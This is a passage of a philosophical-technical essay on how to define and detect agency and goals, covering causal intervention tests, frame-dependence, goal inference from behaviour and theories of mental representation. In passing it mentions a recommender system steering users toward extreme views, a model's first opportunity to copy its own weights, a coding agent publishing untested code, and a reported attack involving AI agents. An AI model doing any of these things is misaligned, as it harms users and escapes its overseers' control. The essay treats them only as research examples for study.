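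Flint's notion of retargetability may help with this. A tiny change to the robot's memory can give the whole system a new target, whereas no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. Retargeting a tree would require editing the DNA in all its cells. A small state that redirects the rest of the system when changed looks very much like a stored goal, and Flint suggests that such changes may point to something like an agent. But the definition doesn't require a system to have such a state. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that this kind of redirection can show which variables are decisions, because changing almost anything in a system changes the outcome.

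### The causal definition

Kenton and colleagues start from the idea that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

Structural causal models make this exact. Such a model has variables and, for each one, an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and random noise. In the mouse example from the first section, $D$ is the mouse's choice of left or right, $X$ is the square it ends up in and $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese. The choice affects the square and the square affects the cheese, so the arrows run $D\to X\to U$. An intervention replaces one of the equations. For example, $\mathrm{do}(X=\text{right})$ means that the experimenter puts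 the mouse in the right-hand square regardless of its choice.

A model with only these variables can't represent the mouse changing its habits. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a **mechanism variable**, written with a tilde, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. $\tilde X$ is the state of the ice, summarised by the probability $p$ that the mouse moves the way it meant to. $\tilde U$ is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence one another. For example, the law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. The assumption fails here because the mouse's policy depends on both $p$ and $q$.

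Going right gets the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. Subtracting the corresponding probability for going left gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{left}]=(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

so right is the better choice when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it.

| Chance of moving as intended ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Value of going right | Value of going left |
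|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It also goes left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. But it keeps going right when $q$ drops only to 0.6. An experimenter who tried only this last change would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

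The mouse also needs a chance to adapt. Suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in nearly every trial for several weeks. This intervenes on the mechanism $\tilde U$, and the mouse can learn from it. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has a habit of running right, then secretly moves the cheese to the left in a single trial, the mouse runs right and misses it. This second intervention changes $U$ without giving the mouse a chance to change its policy, so the failure isn't evidence about whether the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues call the first kind of intervention pre-policy and the second post-policy.

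### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

If nobody knows in advance which variables are decisions, Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm begins by looking for causal arrows. To find out whether one variable directly influences another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies only the first and checks whether the second changes. Repeating this for every pair, mechanisms included, produces a complete diagram. The algorithm then labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as **terminal**. The arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

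1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects anything further on.
2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects anything further on.

The first condition separates ends from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it lands, a mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting.

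The second condition excludes changes that happen for no purpose. A steel pipe widens in hot weather, and it would widen just as much if no water flowed through it. But if a machine carried the mouse to the same square whatever the mouse chose, the mouse's policy would no longer depend on where the cheese is.

A second algorithm identifies the agents from the diagram. It classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into the variable's mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In this example, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is the same agent's utility, and $X$ is neither.

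This procedure can correct mistakes in a safety analysis. A system that recommends online content may push users towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing them. This looks safe in the usual diagram, but engineers commonly build the user model from past clicks, which depend on how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the policy that training produces. On the causal definition, the system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

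The algorithms can also find more agents than expected. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The algorithms classify these as two agents. The actor's goal is a high rating, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. Neither has reward as its goal, although the whole system seems to pursue it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by showing that a simpler model, in which a single agent maximises reward, faithfully summarises the detailed one.

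### What the algorithms assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent, and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, including after any change to the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
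- Only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

They describe two cases in which the first assumption fails. In the first, a human and a robot share a single goal, and the algorithms merge them into one agent. In the second, two agents each affect only the other's payoff, and the algorithms can overlook one of them. That agent might still gain by adopting a policy that changes what the other does, as people do when they make credible promises.

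No real mouse meets the second assumption. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds every decision but may label other things as decisions too. One of these conditions is that the system has some way of responding to the change.

Because of the fourth assumption, the theorem shows only that the algorithms find the decisions and utilities in a system that already has them. It doesn't show that anything that responds in this way should be called an agent, which has to be judged from cases. In an online discussion of the paper, Kenton and colleagues said that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, and that the experiments are valuable mainly because they could be run in principle.

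Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent more directly, as a mechanism whose response is rational for a given utility function in every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. They point out that everything is then an agent for a constant utility function, since no response is better than any other. The doom environment, in which success never occurs, raises the same difficulty. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts, which excludes the rock in the pipe. Taken literally, however, the steel pipe that widens in the heat still qualifies, because widening is rational under a constant utility function. To exclude the pipe, an analyst must also rule out constant utility functions or use Kenton and colleagues' second condition.

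### Verdicts on the test cases

The rock isn't an agent on the causal definition, because a wider pipe wouldn't change the rock's size. Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on what the system includes. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, an existing thermostat keeps behaving the same way, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process behind a frozen policy, such as the robot's, as an agent, but say the frozen policy itself generally isn't one.

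The chess network without search behaves like the robot. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, the network would keep avoiding stalemates in winning positions until it was retrained. It would probably still count as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' comparison.

Including the creation process allows very simple systems to count as agents. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. They replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects a decision by evolution and inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. By this reasoning, a bacterium's attraction to sugar also inherits its agency from evolution. Kenton and colleagues would like to separate such cases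 from "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving further. They think that humans would qualify and that an ant probably wouldn't, but they describe these thoughts as half-developed.

Both verdicts are useful. The training process helps explain what a frozen policy is good at and which goal its behaviour serves. The verdict on the policy alone matters after deployment, because a system that can't adapt will keep doing what used to work even when that no longer works.

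### A language model that reads about a change

Suppose a coding agent has two commands, one that puts a new version of a website on a test server and another that publishes it to customers. The company then swaps what the two commands do and says so in the agent's prompt. If a competent language model is asked to test a new version, it will probably use the command it would previously have avoided, even though its weights haven't changed.

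In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2023) use Dennett's ranking of agents by how they adapt, from lowest to highest: through evolution, through experience, through planning or by learning from others. They put language models at the highest level because people can teach them things in the prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. The coding agent adapts faster than the mouse, because a single sentence is enough to make it adapt.

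It is less clear whether the model's policy has changed. If the prompt is one of the model's observations, the swap leaves the rule that maps prompts to commands unchanged, and the model is another frozen policy. If the prompt sets up a policy for the task that follows, the new sentence produces a new policy and the model passes the test. This is one of several ways the result depends on which variables are chosen.

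The same problem arises for people. McGregor and colleagues describe a system by its response to every possible sequence of inputs, which for a person would include every sentence they might hear. Damage and repair aside, nothing that happens to a person changes this list of responses, because it already includes what they would do after learning that the cheese had moved. The causal definition therefore makes sense only if a policy covers a limited period, such as one trial or one task, and earlier events count as influences on it. Kenton and colleagues meet this condition for the mouse by letting it adapt only between trials. In a comment on their work, Roman Leventov objects that people who reflect on what they are doing can switch policies in response to a single event, so there may be no clear boundary between an observation and a change of policy.

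A system with frozen weights can still be an agent if a policy covers one task. A language model that keeps earlier information in its prompt can adapt, but a robot that responds only to its current camera image can't.

### Whether the system has to be aware of the change

A firm that doesn't know its customers have changed won't adjust its price in response, but it is still an agent. The causal definition therefore requires a system to adapt only when it is aware of the change, and Kenton and colleagues use words such as "knew" and "aware" to explain it. If being aware means having a true belief about the effects of one's actions, the definition requires an accurate internal representation of those effects.

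*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) adopts the definition and accepts this consequence. Its version requires a system to have an outcome model, which represents how the system's actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that model changes. According to the paper, the thermostat has no such model, and a language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. Because the relevant change is in the system's outcome model, anyone applying this version has to work out what that model represents.

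Carey argues that representation is unavoidable even in the original version. An arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy can't be literal, because the result of an action can't influence the earlier choice that led to it. Something earlier has to stand in for the result, and Carey thinks this can only be a representation of the action's influence. He doubts there is an objective answer to how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be to count as a belief.

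Kenton and colleagues answer with a model of repeated choices. Suppose a gambler plays two rounds on a machine with several levers. The machine's odds affect the reward in the first round, and that reward affects which lever the gambler prefers in the second. If the modeller leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the diagram and treats the two rounds as sharing the same mechanisms, the diagram has an arrow from the odds to the gambler's policy. That arrow summarises a chain of causes that runs forwards in time.

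A mouse's response to cheese can meet both conditions for a terminal arrow even if the mouse follows a very simple rule. Suppose it repeats its last choice if that choice led to cheese and otherwise switches sides. With the original odds, a trip to the right succeeds with probability 0.7 and a trip to the left with probability 0.3. The mouse therefore switches after 30% of its trips to the right and 70% of its trips to the left, so in the long run it goes right 70% of the time. When $q$ falls to 0.1, it goes right 30% of the time. If a machine always carried it to the right-hand square, both choices would have the same chance of success, and as long as it sometimes missed the cheese, it would choose each side half the time whatever the odds.

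This mouse adapts, though it doesn't choose optimally. It finds cheese in 58% of trials, when always going to the better side would bring 70%. All it keeps from one trial to the next is which way it went and whether it got cheese. The experimenter doesn't need to call this record a representation, though one could, or to know what any state of the mouse's brain refers to. To find out whether the goal is cheese or only its smell, the experimenter can put the two in different squares and see which one the mouse comes to choose. So for systems that learn from repeated trials, a description of the training conditions can replace the appeal to awareness.

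A negative result is harder to interpret. A mouse that keeps going right may be indifferent to cheese, or it may learn slowly. Kenton and colleagues measure the policy after learning has settled, which strictly speaking takes infinitely many trials. Some changes happen only once. For example, an analyst may want to know what a model would do with its first opportunity to copy its own weights, but can't give it thousands of real opportunities and wait for its behaviour to settle.

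Telling the system about the change works differently from giving it trials, although it seems to solve the same problem. Ice makes the mouse slip whether or not anyone understands ice, whereas a sentence about two commands is connected to them only because the people who use the language connect them. Suppose a thermostat has a switch that reverses its output, and an engineer flips it whenever someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, so that the thermostat behaves correctly after every replacement. The engineer has reprogrammed the thermostat, and it would be odd to say that the engineer had informed it of the change. The natural explanation of the difference is that an informed system works out what to do from the message's description of the world, and this explanation relies on the message having content for the system.

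A purely behavioural account could instead distinguish agents by the range of changes they respond to. The switch responds to one change, whereas a language model may respond sensibly to thousands of different messages, including new wordings and combinations that nobody planned for. To test this, an experimenter has to know what the messages mean in English, but not what the model's internal states refer to. This makes the test easier to run, and it gives good evidence when the model does adapt.

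If the model reads the message and still uses the old command, it may have misunderstood the message, treated it as false, or lacked the goal under test. The experimenter could ask it what each command now does. If it answers correctly but still publishes the untested version, its goal is probably not the one it was given. But this inference assumes that the model's answer reflects what it believes about the commands, an assumption that the trials with the mouse did not require.

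## How the verdict depends on the observer's choices

Anyone who applies one of the definitions above must first make choices. Orseau and colleagues chose which devices and goals to compare, and Kenton and colleagues chose which variables to put in their diagrams. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition of agency can avoid such choices. They call the full set of choices a frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, much as a train has a speed only relative to something else.

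### The argument of Abel and colleagues

Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, which they divide into four conditions. They expect other definitions to lead to the same result. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To have agency, a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal.
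2. Whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a choice that an observer has to make.
3. Whether a system has agency therefore depends on those choices.

The second premise carries most of the weight, and they defend it separately for each condition.

The computer scientist Nan Jiang gives an example in which the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places. A learning program processes its observations with a neural network. An analyst can treat the whole program as the agent, or only the last few layers of the network, so that the earlier layers belong to the environment. Jiang proved that the optimal policy, among other things, can depend on this choice. The last layers receive only a summary of the original observation, and the best policy based on that summary may perform worse than the best policy based on the full observation.

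The verdict also depends on whether the observer draws the system's boundary to include its random number generator. The policy is random if the generator is inside the boundary, but deterministic if it is outside, because each random number is then another input. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of beliefs and goals only if it is deterministic, so moving the boundary changes whether any such combination exists, even though the program stays the same.

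The same problem arises when copies of a language model exchange messages. In the attack on Hugging Face that Levine describes, a single AI agent's goal came from outside if the analyst draws the boundary around that agent, but from inside if the boundary surrounds the whole group. The choice of boundary matters for any definition that requires an agent to set its own goals.

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't determine which side of a boundary is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats both agents and environments as rules that take in one kind of signal and produce another, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

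Abel and colleagues use the example of a wrecking ball knocking over a wall to show that the source of an action also depends on a choice. The ball and its operator are a better candidate than the wall for the source of the fall. In a diagram that contains only the ball and the wall, the ball is the source. Adding the operator makes the operator the source, and adding the manager who ordered the demolition might move the source again. Kenton and colleagues say that their method finds agents relative to the variables in the model.

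If a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 °C, whatever its sensor reads, an observer can say that this is its goal. An observer can equally say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from these, and Abel and colleagues think that any such principle is part of the frame.

Adaptation depends on which changes in behaviour count, as the example of the coding agent with frozen weights showed. Abel and some of his colleagues had already shown in 2023 that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes the analyst considers meaningful. For example, a mouse that always goes left seems not to adapt. But if the analyst's two basic behaviours are "left on odd days, right on even days" and the reverse, the mouse switches between them every day, so it counts as adaptive.

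The examples show that an analyst should state the frame, but not that every verdict depends on it. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible frames can give opposite verdicts on the source of action in some cases, and on adaptation in many systems. Other systems might get the same verdict in every plausible frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that someone has to make them. The best support for this stronger claim comes from mathematical results about goals.

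### Goals that fit any behaviour

Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng found the simplest of these results when they developed inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, as does the doom environment of McGregor and colleagues. An analyst can exclude such functions and, if the system is optimal, can narrow down the rest by watching it in many environments.

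Watching doesn't help in the same way if the system makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. The pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if

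$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Every reward function fits every policy when paired with a suitable planner, since the planner can ignore the reward function and output that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's entire policy, so further observation can't remove the ambiguity.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right in each of four rooms, and the cheese is always on the right. The mouse goes right in the three lit rooms and left in the dark one. At least four pairs fit this behavior.

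| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Get cheese | Picks the best option in the light and the worst in the dark |
| Avoid cheese | Picks the worst option in the light and the best in the dark |
| Go right in the light and left in the dark | Always picks the best option |
| None | Goes right in the light and left in the dark, whatever the goal |

Most people would choose the top row and say that the mouse wants cheese but gets confused in the dark. The obvious justification is that this is the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They define the reversed planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, so that

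$$-p(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi.$$

The program for the mouse that avoids cheese is therefore the same as the program for the mouse that wants it, except for two added minus signs. For any behaviour, a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

The pairs in the two bottom rows may be even simpler. A program for any of the four pairs can also produce the mouse's policy by applying the planner to the goal, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The bottom two pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so they are among the simplest available.

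Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic pair for humans is considerably more complicated. They mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include this bias, its exact strength, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct pair.

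Choosing the wrong pair could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an AI system that doesn't know which reward function a person has. Whatever policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people have no goals. Because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, they infer that people share "normative assumptions" that weren't learned from observation. An analyst of AI systems needs such assumptions too, even when the system has been given instructions. If a robot fetches cheese when told to, the analyst can say that it adopted that goal and pursued it, or that it adopted the opposite goal and pursued it badly.

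The theorem takes only behaviour as evidence, but an analyst who also examines the system's internals still has to interpret them. Suppose an engineer reverses the sign of a number inside a network, and also reverses how every later part of the network uses that number. The network behaves exactly as before. A high value for cheese therefore doesn't show by itself that the network is trying to get cheese. The analyst also needs to know whether the value represents something to achieve or something to avoid.

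### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise both behavioural tests and attempts to find goals inside a system. Among the behavioural tests, they mainly criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Wandering at random is then as good as any other strategy, so the mouse behaves like one with no interest in cheese. Its score is zero, but no behaviour could score higher in this maze, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is a fair warning about low scores, though an experimenter can avoid the problem by putting cheese in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that can separate weak motivation from weak ability. It first measures what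 a system can do, then compares its behaviour on a larger task with the best that those abilities allow.

Ambiguity about the goal is harder to remove. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese within the next minute. An experimenter can separate two of these goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread. But someone can always add another detail to the description of the goal, so the experimenter has to stop somewhere. The result depends on which goals the experimenter chose to compare.

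The next example has two mice, each of which can smell the cheese and watch the other. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG's diagrams model a single agent in an environment that behaves according to fixed probabilities. Game theory can model the mice reasoning about each other, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

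This shows that goal-directedness may be impractical to measure, but not that it depends on the observer. The best opening move in chess is also too hard to calculate, but it is the same for every observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Looking inside the system is also difficult, because two systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a single system may use different mechanisms at different times. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, so the researchers infer that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights.

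The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so running it on examples of both tasks would show which one it had learned. The information was therefore in the weights, but the classifiers failed to extract it. The classifiers were also given raw weights, whereas studies such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examine a network's activity during a task.

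A better argument is that an agent's goal can depend partly on its surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An astronaut who thinks she is heading for the Evening Star is in fact heading for Venus. Even a perfect readout of the mouse's brain might show only "yellow", and the analyst would need a theory of reference to decide whether that state is about cheese.

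Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops, without attributing specific goals to them. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. With simulations, researchers must still choose which environment to build and which behaviour to record. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation may become outdated when people start using the agents in new ways.

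### Why the choices need not be arbitrary

A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so speed is not a matter of opinion even though it depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues do not define a frame mathematically, so they have no such rule. They leave it to future work to determine which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate.

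Some frames are clearly worse than others by that standard. The description of the mouse that switches behaviour every day predicts its movements correctly, but "always goes left" does so in fewer words. Experiments can also rank frames. If someone claims that a thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, an experimenter can open a window and see whether it compensates. The broken thermostat won't compensate, so a frame that attributes this goal to it fails when conditions change.

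The purpose of an analysis can also settle a choice, such as where to draw a system's boundary. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Someone studying how a blind person finds the way has reason to include the cane. An engineer who wants to know which part of an AI system to switch off has reason to draw boundaries around parts that can be switched off separately.

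*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds such choices into its formal definition of an agent. The analyst specifies what counts as outside the system, which large-scale patterns count as objects, how far ahead to look for the effects of actions, and what policy keeps the system in existence. According to the paper, these choices don't make agency an arbitrary effect of observation, because they are part of specifying what is under study. The paper compares systems only under matching choices, which prevents unfair comparisons, but two analysts who start from different choices may still disagree.

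Another response is to look for agency in the system's own mechanism. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that verdicts based on the intentional stance may vary with how much agency the observer assumes, and it tries to define a mechanism by which a system starts its own actions. It says this mechanism presupposes a distinction between the system and its environment, but doesn't try to explain how a system could draw that distinction for itself. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also favours examining mechanisms over behaviour, because a system without real agency could mimic the behaviour. But it notes that boundaries are often fuzzy, especially where one information-processing system operates inside another. Looking at mechanisms may therefore reduce the observer's role in judging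 goals and actions, but the observer still has to choose the system's boundary.

### Kosoy's scoring rule

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to rank goals. *PreDCA*, a summary of her plan for an AI system that infers what its user wants, gives the probability that a system $G$ has the utility function $U$ as

$$\Pr[U]\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\in\xi}\left[U(\pi)\ge U(G^*)\right]}.$$

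$K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$, and $G^*$ is the policy the system follows. The denominator is the probability that a policy drawn from the distribution $\xi$ does at least as well as $G^*$. The rule therefore favours goals that are simple to state and that a random policy would rarely achieve as well as the system does. It takes the system's boundary as given and doesn't require knowing what the system's internal states refer to.

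The mouse with four rooms has 16 possible policies, assumed here to be equally likely. Each goal's score in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the denominator.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | Bits earned |
|---|---|---|
| Get cheese | 5 of 16 | 1.68 |
| Avoid cheese | 15 of 16 | 0.09 |
| Go right in the light and left in the dark | 1 of 16 | 4.00 |
| None | 16 of 16 | 0.00 |

If getting cheese and avoiding cheese are equally simple goals, Kosoy's rule makes getting cheese three times as probable as avoiding it. This is because the rule assumes that systems tend to be good at achieving their goals, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. The assumption seems reasonable for most animals and trained networks, but the mouse's behaviour doesn't prove it.

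The third, contrived goal is a more serious problem. It scores higher than getting cheese unless it takes at least 2.3 more bits to state, and its lead grows with more data. Suppose there are forty rooms, ten of them dark, and the mouse behaves as before. About one random policy in 900 finds as much cheese as the mouse does, so the cheese goal scores 9.8 bits. Only one policy in $2^{40}$ goes right in every lit room and left in every dark one, so the contrived goal scores 40 bits, though it takes hardly any longer to state than before.

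A commenter on *PreDCA* raised the same objection about people. If all sequences of actions are equally likely, a person who lives long enough will appear to have the goal of acting exactly as their own brain would. The proposed solution is a distribution $\xi$ that favours simple policies. "Right unless it's dark" is then quite a likely random policy, so matching it scores few bits. Getting cheese also scores few bits, because "always go right" is just as simple. The mouse's behaviour is too simple to provide much evidence of any goal. A better candidate is a system with a simple goal but complex behaviour, such as a chess network.

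In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy develops this into a measure of agency that also allows for the system's beliefs. Roughly, it counts how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language changes the score only by a bounded amount, which matters less the higher the score is. Kosoy expects different languages to lead to roughly the same goal for a highly agentic policy, though she doesn't expect a rock to have any one correct utility function. If so, the observer's choices would matter mainly for borderline cases.

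Kosoy conjectured that an ideally rational policy determines its utility function almost completely, but the conjecture was false as she stated it. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that if you change the value of a strange Go position that a good player would never reach, the player's strategy stays optimal, so you can't infer that value from the strategy. Kosoy agreed and suggested that a weaker version might hold.

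Another commenter pointed out that a program can be highly agentic and still get a low score. A chess program that searches every possible continuation is short, because the rules of chess and the search procedure are easy to write down. Its policy therefore counts as simple, and matching it gives a score of only a few bits, even though the program would play perfectly with enough time. Kosoy replied that she regards the current version as a toy model, and that a realistic one would also count the computing time a policy needs. The chess program's score would then depend on how many bits someone decided a given amount of computing time was worth.

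## What makes an internal state refer to something

A theory of reference has to determine whether a state in a mouse's brain is about cheese, yellow things or nothing at all, and it must also allow the state to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) treats these two requirements as a single task. A belief that today is sunny can be false on a rainy day only if the rain doesn't change what the belief is about.

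The theory also can't explain a state's meaning by assuming some other meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts thoughts with the sign "%", which means percent because people agreed to use it that way. If researchers label part of a neural network "knight", the label shows what the researchers mean, so the network's own state needs another source of content. Philosophers have proposed several sources, but Shea (2018) observes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that no theory has won wide acceptance.

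### The frog and the pellet

When something small, dark and moving passes a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and the frog snaps at the object, which is usually a fly. If an experimenter rolls a small black pellet past instead, the frog snaps at that too, and it seems to have made a mistake.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's signal, so the signal means "fly or pellet" and is correct in response to either. The cause of any apparent error becomes part of what the state represents, so the state is never wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

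It doesn't help to say that a signal refers to whatever it correlates with most strongly. Suppose flies cause 95 of every 100 signals and pellets cause the other five. The signal correlates better with small dark moving things than with flies. It correlates at least as well with a certain pattern of light on the retina, and if it refers to that pattern, it is almost never wrong.

The same problem arises for neural networks. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and a direction is a weighted combination of these numbers that an analyst can track across inputs. Researchers usually look for features, such as those in the chess network, as directions. Lin and colleagues reported 67% accuracy for the checkmate-threat feature, which assumes that the feature is about threats of checkmate. If it is about a coarser pattern, such as a queen with an open line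 towards the king, it may have been right every time.

### Information and causes

Dretske's definition of action relies on a theory of content that starts from information. A state indicates a condition if the condition is certain to hold given the state and suitable background circumstances. Smoke may indicate a fire, but it can't indicate a fire that isn't there. To explain how a state can misrepresent, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since it can fail to perform that function.

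He realised that a function may not single out one content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated low oxygen by indicating the field's direction.

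Dretske's answer was to require that a system be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Its internal state then wouldn't indicate any fixed list of cues, so the thing itself would be the best candidate for what the state refers to. A frog that detects flies only by their size, darkness and movement wouldn't meet this requirement. The chess network could learn new cues to a checkmate threat during training, but not once its weights are frozen. Philosophers dispute whether the requirement solves the problem, and it seems to imply that innate perception can't be mistaken. Dretske later dropped it as a general condition.

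One could instead count only causes that operate in normal conditions, which might exclude pellets. But light on the retina also causes the frog's signal in normal conditions. It is also hard to define normal conditions except as those in which the signal is correct, and that definition would assume the content the theory has to explain.

Fodor's solution relies on what *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* calls an "asymmetric dependence between nomic relations" (relations governed by laws), rather than on functions or normal conditions. Someone may take a fox for a dog at dusk. Foxes wouldn't cause the thought of a dog if dogs didn't, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. The thought is therefore about dogs. The same reasoning suggests that the frog's state is about small dark moving things, because a frog that stopped responding to those would also stop responding to flies. Responding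 to a pellet is then not an error. Likewise, if the chess feature detects threats by detecting a coarser pattern, it is about the pattern.

### Selected functions

In teleosemantic theories, a thing's function comes from its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, and a damaged heart keeps this function even if it can no longer pump. Likewise, an internal state can fail to match what selection or learning shaped it to match.

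Ruth Millikan explains a state's content by how the rest of the system uses it. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that moves the tongue consumes it. On her account, the signal's content is whatever it had to correspond to for the tongue mechanism to help frogs survive in the past. That was food, so the signal is false when a pellet triggers it. The signal only had to coincide with food often enough for frogs to benefit. Critics point out that a fly doesn't benefit the frog if the fly is infected or a crow is waiting nearby, so Millikan's method might make the content "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

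Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. Selection can't have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value, because the system has never been sensitive to it. On her theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. A frog can still be wrong, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Neander says the signal doesn't refer to the light on the retina, because selection favoured responding to that light only as a means of responding to the object.

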